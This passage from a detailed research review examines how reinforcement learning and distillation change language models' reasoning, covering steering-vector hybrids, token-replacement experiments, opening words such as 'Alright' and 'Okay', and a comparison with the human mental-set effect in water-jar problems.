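The program intervened more often for the distilled models and achieved less. As a second piece of evidence, Venhoff and colleagues report that the vectors could make a base model predict an RL-trained model's words much more accurately than a distilled model's. They describe the two findings as independent, but the hybrids use the same vectors, so vectors that fit poorly would produce both results.

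The moves in the table are smaller than the strategies in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment. For the largest RL-trained model, about half of the interventions on MATH500 triggered some form of calculation. The hybrid experiment therefore shows more about choosing the next step than about choosing between, say, algebra and induction. None of the four RL-trained models has a category devoted to checking or backtracking, although the largest has one for weighing options. Three of the four distilled models have one for checking. The hybrid in the example checked its first answer, so the program must have produced the check through categories with other names.

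### How the results changed between versions

An earlier version, from October 2025, reached a different conclusion about distillation. It covered the four distilled models and QwQ-32B, with these results on MATH500:

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Distilled, 8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
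| Distilled, 14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
| Distilled, 32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

Venhoff and colleagues initially suggested that distillation might also mainly teach a model when to use moves it already had. In the final version, the average for distilled models fell to 11 percent, and QwQ-32B, previously the best result, fell to about 20 percent, so they now make the claim only for reinforcement learning.

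The method had changed in several ways, and it is impossible to tell from the two sets of results which change mattered most. One likely candidate is how the program chose a vector's strength. In October, it tried several strengths at each steered position and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so the reasoning model helped choose the words as well as the move. In the final version, the strength depends only on the base model's activation, which makes the test stricter.

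QwQ-32B also moved between groups. An intermediate abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones, while the final version puts QwQ-32B in its own group. The separate group accurately describes its training, but including it with the RL-trained models would lower their average from 76 to about 65 percent, with every pair weighted equally.

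The October version includes the most informative controls. They used QwQ-32B, and each removed one part of the hybrid:

| Version of the hybrid | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, random vectors in place of the learned ones | 77.2% |
| General vector, learned vectors for randomly chosen moves | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

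The general vector was an extra one that did not belong to any category. It made the base model's answers fuller and more self-contained, instead of the bare list of steps the model tended to give alone. It accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, so almost two-thirds of the improvement came from a general change in style. The other 7.6 points required the right vectors at the right moments. Learned vectors for random moves added only 1 point to the general vector's score, and random vectors at the right moments added 0.4.

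Those last two differences are too small to interpret on 500 problems, since the same base model scored 59.4 percent in one comparison and 63.4 percent in another. The 7.6-point difference is more convincing and is the best evidence in either version that timing matters. The final version trains only category vectors and the strength network, without a general vector. Its category vectors may have absorbed some of the same change in style, so the 76 percent figure does not measure timing alone.

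Nasvytis (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, tried to reproduce the October result for the smallest distilled model on GSM8K. Venhoff and colleagues had reported 83.8 percent for the base model and 80.8 for both the hybrid and the reasoning model. Nasvytis got 78.4 for the base model, 59.4 for the hybrid and 70.2 for the reasoning model, even with a program that accepted a wider range of answer formats than the original code. The original code used GPT-4.1 as a judge by default, which Nasvytis could not afford, and differences in grading may explain part of the shortfall. This attempt has little bearing on the claim about reinforcement learning, because the original hybrid also did not improve on this base model. It shows that the size of the effect can depend heavily on details such as how a program extracts the final answer.

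### Why distilled models might differ

In Venhoff and colleagues' interpretation, distillation can teach a model new moves, whereas RLVR can only reinforce moves the model already tries. Distillation trains the model to predict every word of another model's reasoning, including phrases and sequences of moves that the base model would almost never produce. In production-rule terms, RLVR orders the rules a model already has, while distillation can add new ones.

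Backtracking is a more detailed example. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* derives a steering vector from a base model's activations on solutions written by a distilled model. The vector can steer backtracking in the distilled model, but according to a summary published by MATS, a research training program, it does not make the base model backtrack. The researchers conclude that distillation connected an existing representation to a new behavior. In a production system, this would be like adding a rule whose condition tests a fact that was already in working memory but that no rule had used for this purpose. Calling backtracking either a new skill or an existing one is therefore incomplete.

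*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found a similar contrast in image generators. It compared steering vectors with LoRA, a method that makes compact changes to a model's weights, using the same number of adjustable values for each. LoRA recovered detectably more of the improvement than steering vectors did after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples, but not after reinforcement learning. The contrast therefore does not seem limited to mathematics or to one family of language models.

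However, the nine pairs do not isolate the training method. All the purely RL-trained models come from one project, and all the distilled ones had the same teacher. The two groups share a base model only at 32 billion parameters. The distilled models' style, full of hesitations and self-addressed remarks, is also further from the base model's. Vectors might fail to reproduce that style even if the mathematical moves were the same. The autoencoder may also have failed for some models. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, 82 percent of the interventions on MATH500 fell into one category, restating the problem, so the category gave little information about which move to make.

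A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one base model on the same problems and to the same accuracy, one by reinforcement learning (RL) and the other by imitation. If the RL-trained copy still produced a much better hybrid, the teacher's style and the choice of base model would be less plausible explanations for the difference.

### Does the reasoning model supply only the timing?

The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, so some of that model's skill may affect the answer. Suppose the base model is about to write 7 × 8 = 54, while the reasoning model's most likely answer is 56. The disagreement triggers the vector for calculation. The vector does not contain the number 56, but it could make 54 less likely, and 56 might be the base model's next most likely answer. The answer would then improve because the reasoning model is better at multiplication, but the experiment would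 attribute the improvement to knowing when to calculate.

The signals can carry enough information for this to matter. If the program steers 12 percent of tokens and chooses among 15 vectors, the reasoning model can convey at most about 1 bit per token, or 500 bits over a 500-token answer. Nine bits are enough to identify a whole number from 1 to 500. The hybrid probably does not transmit answers as a code, because the same few vectors have to serve every problem. However, corrections like the one above can happen without a code, since they need only a disagreement at the right place.

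Venhoff and colleagues' October controls count against the simplest version of this objection. If any disturbance at the right moment were enough to correct the base model, random vectors should have worked much better than they did. But a calculation vector could still make the base model calculate more accurately. To test that, researchers could replace the reasoning model with a selector that reads only the base model's activations. If this hybrid performed as well, the timing could not depend on the reasoning model having worked out the next step.

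The program fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens, so they might promote particular words more than kinds of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues replied in October that 15 vectors could not store the right words for hundreds of different problems. This is a good reply to the idea that the vectors contain solutions, but a few generic words can also change how an answer develops. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors directly. The vector in the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "To" or "Step," and an answer that begins with "Step" is likely to continue in steps.

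The prompts may have added to this effect. In the final version, the base model and the hybrid received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues left the instruction out so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. This makes the comparison between the base model and the hybrid fair, but some of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model may reflect the missing instruction. Vectors that only get the base model to show its work would close that part of the gap.

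Experiments that do not use a reasoning model give the main conclusion some independent support. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors, and the resulting models matched fully trained ones on standard mathematics benchmarks. Such small changes have little room to store new methods of solving problems. However, the vectors are the same at every token, so they do not specify when to use each move. The base model must make different moves at different times in response to a constant adjustment, which suggests that it already had some ability to time the moves as well as make them.

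*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) provides another example of training that changes access to a skill. It studied models that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning in the mode without reasoning raised accuracy, largely because the models began to show behavior from the reasoning mode. They had already learned to reason earlier in training, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can redirect an existing skill, but it does not show that the skill came from the base model.

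The quarter of the gap that the hybrids did not recover could be new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that RLVR can greatly improve how well a model executes a strategy it already uses, and a hybrid with frozen weights would miss most of that improvement. The missing quarter could also reflect imperfect vectors. Results varied enough between training runs that Venhoff and colleagues trained three sets of vectors for each pair and used the set that did best on separate problems. In the image generators, vectors fitted to imitate an RL-trained model recovered most of its gain, while vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning exceeded it, so the shortfall there came from the fitting rather than a limit on what vectors can do.

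The proportions may also differ outside mathematics. The autoencoders found categories for stating legal rules and applying them to facts, but every test of the hybrids used mathematics, a subject in which Qwen's base models already do well. A base model with little ability in a subject has fewer useful moves for a selector to trigger. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines the same question by replacing a small share of the base model's tokens, without using autoencoders or steering vectors.

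## Replacing four percent of a base model's tokens

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid steered a base model toward a kind of move, but the base model still generated the wording. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, in which the reasoning model generated some of the tokens itself. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy of it that they had trained by RLVR.

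At every step, both models receive the text generated so far, and a program compares their top choices for the next token. If the choices agree, the program samples the next token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. If they differ, it uses the RL-trained model's top choice.

The test set was 120 problems from four years of AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each. The base model's pass@1 was 10.00 percent and the RL-trained model's was 19.32 percent. With about 4 percent of its tokens replaced by tokens from the RL-trained model, the base model reached 18.44 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain (95 percent interval, 77 to 109). On MATH500, the same procedure recovered the whole gain for this pair of models and 87 to 89 percent for two other pairs.

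The 4 percent figure understates the RL-trained model's influence. Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so each contained around 250 replacements on average, and the program also checked all the remaining tokens against the RL-trained model's top choice. If the base model always wrote its own top choice instead of sampling, the procedure would reproduce the RL-trained model's most likely answer word for word. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran that version on four pairs of models and recovered the RL-trained accuracy exactly, as the procedure guarantees. Their informative finding is that, given the same text, RLVR changed the top choice at only 1 to 4 percent of positions in these pairs, and the new choice was almost always among the base model's top five.

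In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) swapped tokens between a base model and its RL-trained version, in both directions, wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. They also stopped after a set number of swaps and let the original model finish alone. With one RL-trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model, changing about 38 tokens per answer raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 8 to 25 percent, matching the RL-trained model. About 29 changes in the other direction brought the RL-trained model back down to 8 percent. A more strongly trained version, which scored 45 percent, needed 280 changes in one direction and 173 in the other. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Training the same base model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed its probabilities at many more positions,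 which fits the contrast between RLVR and distillation in the hybrid experiment.

### The first word

All 1,920 answers that Zhang and colleagues produced by replacement began with "Alright," the RL-trained model's habitual opening. The base model would usually have begun with "To" or "Assistant." To measure the effect of this one word, they started the base model's answers with "Alright" and let it write the rest with no further replacements. This recovered 35 percent of the gain.

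| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| "Alright," then the base model alone | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright," then the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Replacement with the RL-trained model's top choice | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Replacing a token both stops the base model from sampling at random at that position and supplies a different token. The third row controls for the first effect, with the program stopping the sampling at the same kind of position but writing the base model's own top choice. This added 1.5 points to the effect of the opening, and using the RL-trained model's choice instead added another 3.7. The 1.5-point difference may be noise, since the base model's score varied from about 8.2 to 10.3 percent between runs.

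Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a much larger effect. They started every answer from the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo-3 with a period, a blank line and "Okay." Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for an RL-trained version. RLVR raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," with a comma had a similar effect, but none of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

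The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why an opening recovered a third of the gain in one and nearly all of it in the other. Wang and colleagues allowed answers almost four times as long. They also trained their Qwen model on the easier MATH problems, so later choices may have added less.

Training can make another word trigger reasoning about as well as "okay" does. "Okay" opened 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo-3's training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. The retrained model scored 37.2 percent on MATH500 when its answers started with "Chicken", up from 2.4 percent with the unedited data, and 38.3 percent when they started with "Okay".

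In a production system, such a word would be a new fact in working memory that many later rules test for in their conditions. Its effect would also depend on what else is in working memory. Olmo-3 scored 38 percent without the word "Okay". When Wang and colleagues inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, the model scored about 70 percent, but when they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, the score fell to between 23 and 30 percent.

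### Stronger preferences, less variety

RLVR might only strengthen preferences that the base model already has. In ACT-R, this would correspond to lowering the temperature without changing any rule's utility. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and accepting or rejecting each change.

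On MATH500, power sampling raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while token replacement reached 85.3 percent. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling did not consistently improve on always taking the most likely next token, and it nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

A poor approximation may explain part of this failure, because long answers are hard to sample this way. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that a more faithful approximation helped only when the base model already suited the task. Drawing several answers and keeping the best-scoring one often worked as well or better. Lowering the temperature cannot help when the wrong option has the highest utility.

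RLVR does reduce variety, however. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (counting the first 300 characters), the RL-trained model 3.2 and the replacement procedure 9.7. The cost appears when a model gets many attempts:

| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
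| Replacement | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The RL-trained model's advantage over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, but replacement keeps most of the RL-trained model's accuracy and solves more problems. At 256 attempts, replacement leads the RL-trained model by 6.1 points (interval 0.8 to 11.0). It leads the base model by about as much, but that interval just includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with odds set to match replacement's pass@1, gave only 61.5 percent, so the advantage depends on mixing the models within an answer. Replacement also takes more computation per attempt, because both models must process every token.

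Some of this coverage could come from guessing, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. A procedure that gives more varied answers gets more distinct guesses, which could explain some of the lead over the RL-trained model but not a lead over the base model, whose final answers varied the most.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, training reduces variety by concentrating on one winning strategy. These results show that the accuracy gain does not require all of that loss, because the RL-trained model's choices remain useful in a procedure that keeps more of the base model's variety.

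### Writing "Wait" by rule

The RL-trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. If the benefit came from the word itself, a simple rule for when to write it could provide the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues derived rules from the places where the two models tend to disagree. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to open a new section right after a formula. Another forced "Re," the start of words such as "Re-examining," under a similar condition. They also tried adding a constant to the score of "Re" at every position, which makes it more likely without forcing it.

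| Rule added to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Write "Wait" after a formula, in place of a section header | 4.48% |
| Write "Re" at a similar trigger | 4.32% |
| Both | 2.29% |
| Add 2 to the score of "Re" | 8.54% |
| Add 4 to the score of "Re" | 8.49% |
| Write "Wait" whenever it is among the top five candidates | 6.25% |

Every rule that forced a word lowered accuracy by more than the usual variation between runs. With the top-five rule, all 282 answers that received six or more insertions of "Wait" were wrong, although the RL-trained model uses the word almost that often on average. Those answers may already have been going wrong, since the rule fires only when the base model gives "Wait" a relatively high score. The drop in overall accuracy is therefore better evidence that the insertions did harm.

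This failure shows where the comparison with ACT-R needs care. Adding 2 to the score of "Re" is like raising the utility of a rule that has no conditions, because it multiplies the odds of "Re" against any other token by about 7.4 regardless of the preceding text. The forced rules add a condition, but it is crude, because starting a new section after a formula is often the right next step. The RL-trained model's preference for "Wait" depends on what it has derived so far. To describe that preference as production rules, a modeler would need more specific conditions as well as new utilities. RLVR would then have taught the model something about when a rule applies, which the programmer had to specify in Lovett and Anderson's model.

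The tests do not rule out a better selector. The base model's uncertainty predicts well where RLVR changes its probabilities. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text could rank a heavily changed position above another position 97 to 98 percent of the time. Choosing the right token there is harder. Akgül and colleagues trained base models on the models' own right and wrong attempts, updating them only at uncertain positions. Their method matched or exceeded RLVR on mathematics benchmarks with a few hundred attempts as data. A learned preference that depends on context could therefore work, even though fixed rules did not.

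Uncertainty only partly predicts which tokens need replacing, though. Meng and colleagues found that the more strongly trained of their two models also overrode confident predictions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which tokens to replace. Replacing about 10 percent of tokens was enough to match the RL-trained model when the tokens chosen were those that RLVR had made much less likely. Choosing positions by uncertainty required more replacements.

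The word "Wait" is also an unreliable marker of reflection, which it usually introduces. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) blocked a 7-billion-parameter model from writing such words on grade-school problems. Almost all the answers that had contained reflection still did, mostly in other words. Counting "Wait" would have suggested a large change in strategy when there was little.

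### Are the replaced tokens choices of strategy?

Some of the replaced tokens are clearly strategy choices. One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The base model failed all 16 attempts. In one answer written with replacement, after the text reached a total of 118, the base model's top choice was to open a new section, while the RL-trained model's was "Wait." The answer continued with a check for overlap between the families, which showed that both contain (0, 0) and led to the correct total, 117. The base model wrote most of this check itself, so it was able to do the check but needed a cue to start it.

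Other replacements correct facts about the problem. In a game where a player may remove one or four tokens, the base model's top choice for the number removed was 2, and the RL-trained model's was 4. In a geometry problem, a replacement changed a length from 0 to 6. A mechanism that only selects strategies would not contain these facts.

Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in 38 correct answers, all to problems that the base model had failed in every attempt:

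| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| "Re" | 0.5% |

Few of the replacements look like strategy choices. Across all the answers, one of the most common was "Maybe" for "Perhaps." But a category's share of the replacements does not measure its effect. Numbers make up only 2.2 percent, or about five per answer, but one wrong number can spoil a solution.

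Each replacement also becomes part of both models' input for later tokens. Meng and colleagues found that swapping words a reader would treat as equivalent could still change the reasoning and the result. Replacing "Perhaps" with "Maybe" might therefore change an answer even though the swap expresses no strategy. A word's importance can also vary with its position. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the models differed sharply, although they barely differed at most of its occurrences.

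Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, used a simple classifier to divide tokens into planning and execution. Planning tokens made up 1.9 percent of the base model's text but 33.3 percent of the replacements. This partly supports the strategy reading, but two-thirds of the replacements were execution tokens. The replacements also came from a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, while the base model had 0.6 billion, so they reflected greater skill as well as different preferences. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens at points of strong disagreement between the models raised average accuracy from 13.0 to 29.1 percent, while replacing 25 percent at random raised it only to 26.4 percent.

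*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) found that even a small model could plan an approach to most MATH500 problems, and that RLVR improved execution more than planning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that better execution accounted for somewhat more of the gain than better selection.

On another AIME problem, a good choice failed because the base model lacked the skill to follow through. The problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, and the solution up to that point assumed that the diagonals lie along the axes. After a replacement inserted "Wait," the base model rightly questioned this assumption, but then kept it and answered 959 instead of 480.

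The replacement experiments therefore support the claim that RLVR changes a small share of a model's preferences among tokens and that those changes matter a great deal. They don't establish that RLVR teaches strategy choice, because the changes include corrections and wording as well as choices of move. Replacing only one type of token at a time could separate these effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version of this test that keeps only the reflective words, at the positions where the RL-trained model would write them, and compares the result with a fixed rule that fires equally often. If the well-timed words helped and the rule did not, the benefit would come from the timing of the reflection.

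## Brittleness: strategy choices that depend on irrelevant cues

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which practice with one method kept people from using a simpler one. In each problem, people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars of known size. With jars A, B and C holding 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100, the solver fills B, then pours off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C).

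Luchins's first five problems after a warm-up all required this method. The next five, which Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, list along with the rest of the set, tested whether people would change:

| Problem | Jars A, B, C | Goal | Long method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 | 23 − 3 |
| 7 | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 | 15 + 3 |
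| 8 | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | Fails (gives 42) | 28 − 3 |
| 9 | 18, 48, 4 | 22 | 48 − 18 − 4 − 4 | 18 + 4 |
| 10 | 14, 36, 8 | 6 | 36 − 14 − 8 − 8 | 14 − 8 |

Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) reports that one group of college freshmen used the long method in 77 percent of their solutions to problems 6 and 7. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, German for an attitude or setting, and psychologists now usually call it mental set.

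Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this on 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems before the same kind of test:

| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
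| Solved the problem that only the short method solves | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each group had only about 14 people, so small differences between neighboring groups mean little, but the overall decline is large. Practice made the students faster at the long method but worse at choosing between the two methods. Students given one practice problem took 32 seconds to solve it, while those given 40 took 18 seconds on the last one.

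Shulman argued that persisting with the long method can be sensible, because a practiced solver needs only a few seconds for it and looking for a shortcut could take more time than the shortcut saves. ACT-R's utilities would favor the familiar rule for the same reason. But this reasoning doesn't apply to problem 8, where the familiar method gives the wrong answer and a single subtraction gives the right one.

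A better memory may even make the choice worse. Sovansky and Ohlsson wrote a program that first tries to repeat its last successful solution, and works from the current problem's numbers only if that fails. A version that could remember five steps used the long method on 90 percent of its attempts at problems 6 and 7. A version limited to three steps could not store the four-step solution, so it worked from the numbers and found the short method every time. Among 67 students, those with more working memory also tended to use the short method less, though the correlation was only −0.28. However, the program is a poor model of people with less working memory, because its three-step version failed problem 5 in all ten runs, while every student in the corresponding group solved it.

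Seeing an alternative strategy is also not always enough to make people use it. In an eye-tracking experiment with a different task, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* found that 89 percent of American adults kept using a familiar, inefficient strategy, often after looking at the part of the screen that offered a shortcut. Watching a video of the shortcut made people 24 times as likely to use it as watching a video of the familiar strategy, but 10 of the people who watched the shortcut video still almost never used the shortcut. In Lovett and Schunn's theory, learning depends on which features people notice, but these results suggest that noticing a feature may not be enough to change their choice.

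### What this predicts for language models

In production-rule terms, the practiced solver has learned the rule "if there are three jars, use B − A − 2C," whose condition is too broad. The rule worked on every practice problem, so the solver had no reason to narrow it. A language model rewarded on a narrow set of problems will probably also tie its strategy preferences to whatever cues were present, including cues unrelated to why a strategy works.

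If so, changing an irrelevant detail should change the model's strategy, and forcing it to use another strategy should restore its accuracy, because the skill is still there. If accuracy does not recover, the model either lost the skill or never had it.

Attempts to reproduce mental set itself in language models have been less informative. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9, and 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which has no such shortcut, and varied which kind came first. Models were usually more accurate on the shortcut problems when the problems without a shortcut came first, and the order did not change the number of steps in correct solutions, so the results show no mental set of Luchins's kind. Haq and colleagues nonetheless cited a mental set as the reason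 models wrote longer solutions when told to reason step by step.

The experiment used only six problems of each kind, and three of the twelve published answers are wrong. For 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, for example, the published answer is 15 instead of 19. If the researchers graded with these answers, a perfect model would score 4 out of 6 on the shortcut problems and 5 out of 6 on the others. GPT-4o got these scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes.

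*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. But it ran all nine without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

A direct test on reasoning models would also have to specify what counts as practice. Putting solved water-jar problems in the prompt changes only the text the model reads, while training on them changes its weights. Training is closer to the prediction about rewards.

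### A fork with no stated reason

The most detailed evidence comes from Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* They studied forks in the road, points where a worked solution takes one of several plausible paths without explaining why. One of their examples sets n to 10, defines six other variables and asks for x:

- x = j + 2, where j = l + 17 and l = n + 19
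- h = k + 4, where k = m + 3 and m = n + 12

One chain runs from n through m to h, and another runs from n through l to x. A forward solution computes l = 29, j = 46 and x = 48. Its first step involves a choice between m and l, since both can be computed from n but only l leads to x. A reverse solution starts from x = j + 2, substitutes to get x = l + 19 and then x = n + 38, and reaches the same answer. It involves no choice of path because each variable has only one definition.

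In the experiment, each chain had ten steps. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 solutions, with up to 16 passes through the examples. The models trained on reverse solutions soon reached nearly perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. For the models trained on forward solutions, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell.

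The models' confidence at the fork explains the fall. As training continued, they put increasing probability on a single branch, and by the end they were highly confident in wrong choices as well as right ones. Suppose a model does all the arithmetic correctly but must choose between two branches, one of them right. If it gives each a probability of 50 percent, its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@32 is nearly 100 percent. If it puts 99 percent on one branch, and that branch is right for half the problems, pass@1 is still 50 percent. But on the other half, 32 attempts include a right one only about 28 percent of the time, so average pass@32 falls to about 64 percent.

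The models also often chose another branch when Nguyen and colleagues listed the same equations in a different order, even though the order was irrelevant.

A control experiment kept the forward order but added a sentence before the first step. In one example, it reads that s depends on p, l, m, f, g, v, w, k and o, so the solution will take branch o. With this addition, coverage did not collapse:

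| Model after 16 passes | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| EvoLM-1B | 80% | 100% | 100% |

This rules out the direction of the arithmetic as the cause. The added sentence lists the chain backward from the target, so a model that writes it searches for the right branch before choosing. The original problem contains everything needed to make the choice, but the forward solutions give the model no space to work it out in writing, because it has to trace ten steps before its first word. The control therefore supports training on solutions that include the reasoning behind a choice, but it does not show that a brief justification without that reasoning would help.

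Most of these experiments used imitation. To test reinforcement learning, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples once and then applied the common group-based version of RLVR. Coverage again shrank with forward solutions but not with reverse ones. The loss is therefore not specific to one training method, although the reinforcement learning test covered only this artificial task.

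### Code and prose in the same proportions

Nguyen and colleagues then studied a more realistic choice, between solving grade-school problems in prose and solving them in Python code. They made two training sets, each half prose and half code. In one set, each problem had either a prose solution or a code solution, while in the other, each problem had both.

When each problem had one form, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply. The models came to use almost only code on some test questions and almost only prose on others. When each problem had both forms, the models used a more even mix on each question, and pass@k at large k fell only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

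The first training set can lead a model to learn a false condition for choosing code. If the problems solved in code happen to mention money more often, the rule "if the problem mentions money, write code" will predict the training examples better than chance, although money has no bearing on whether code works better. When the training set includes both forms for every problem, no feature of the problem can predict which form comes next.

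But a model that writes code half the time on every question has not learned when code is better. Mixing the two approaches helps if the user can sample many answers and check them. A user who wants a single good answer needs a model that can tell which problems suit code, and a model doesn't learn that from either training set.

### Okay, To and The

The distilled models that DeepSeek released in 2025 learned from both straightforward solutions and solutions full of checking and backtracking. Nguyen and colleagues found that the first word of an answer largely determined which style followed. "Okay" and "Alright" led to long answers with backtracking, while "To" tended to produce a direct solution. Across four mathematics benchmarks, changing the opening altered accuracy by up to 20 percent and answer length by a factor of up to 5.8. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with "Alright"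 in a base model.

The models' default style was often wrong for the problem. On sums in unfamiliar number bases, they mostly answered directly, and forcing them to backtrack raised performance by up to 60 percent. Asked for 66 + 50 in base 7, the 8-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that the sevens column gives 4 with 1 to carry, but wrote 116. When its answer began with "Okay," it converted both numbers to base 10, got 83, converted back to 146, and confirmed the answer by adding again in base 7.

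On questions about capital cities, the default response was too long. The smallest model named Athens as the capital of Greece when its answer began with "The." When the answer began with "Okay," the model mentioned Athens early but then wrote several paragraphs of doubtful geography and settled on Thessaloniki.

Researchers call these two errors underthinking and overthinking. Since the models made both, a general preference for long or short answers cannot explain them. Forcing a different strategy on the sums recovered much of the lost accuracy, as the second part of the prediction requires. It is less clear which cue misled the models. The prompt for the sums ended with "Let's think step by step," a phrase that often precedes ordinary worked solutions, so it may have triggered the direct style. Putting the same phrase after the questions about capitals would test this.

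Developers can also try to train the choice. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model two modes, answering directly and reasoning first, and made it try each equally often during training. A correct direct answer earned a full bonus for efficiency. For a correct answer with reasoning, they multiplied the bonus by

exp(−α · T/τ)

where T is the length of the answer, τ is the average length of an earlier version's answers to that problem, and α is 0.9 times that version's success rate. An answer of average length keeps about 41 percent of the bonus if the earlier version always solved the problem, and about 91 percent if it succeeded one time in ten. Long reasoning therefore loses more of the bonus on easy problems.

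| Model | AIME 2024, pass@3 | Tokens per answer | GSM-Plus, pass@3 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original distilled model | 46.0% | 14,195 | 79.4% | 590 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 | 85.7% | 1,052 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 58.0% | 8,473 | 85.4% | 1,358 |

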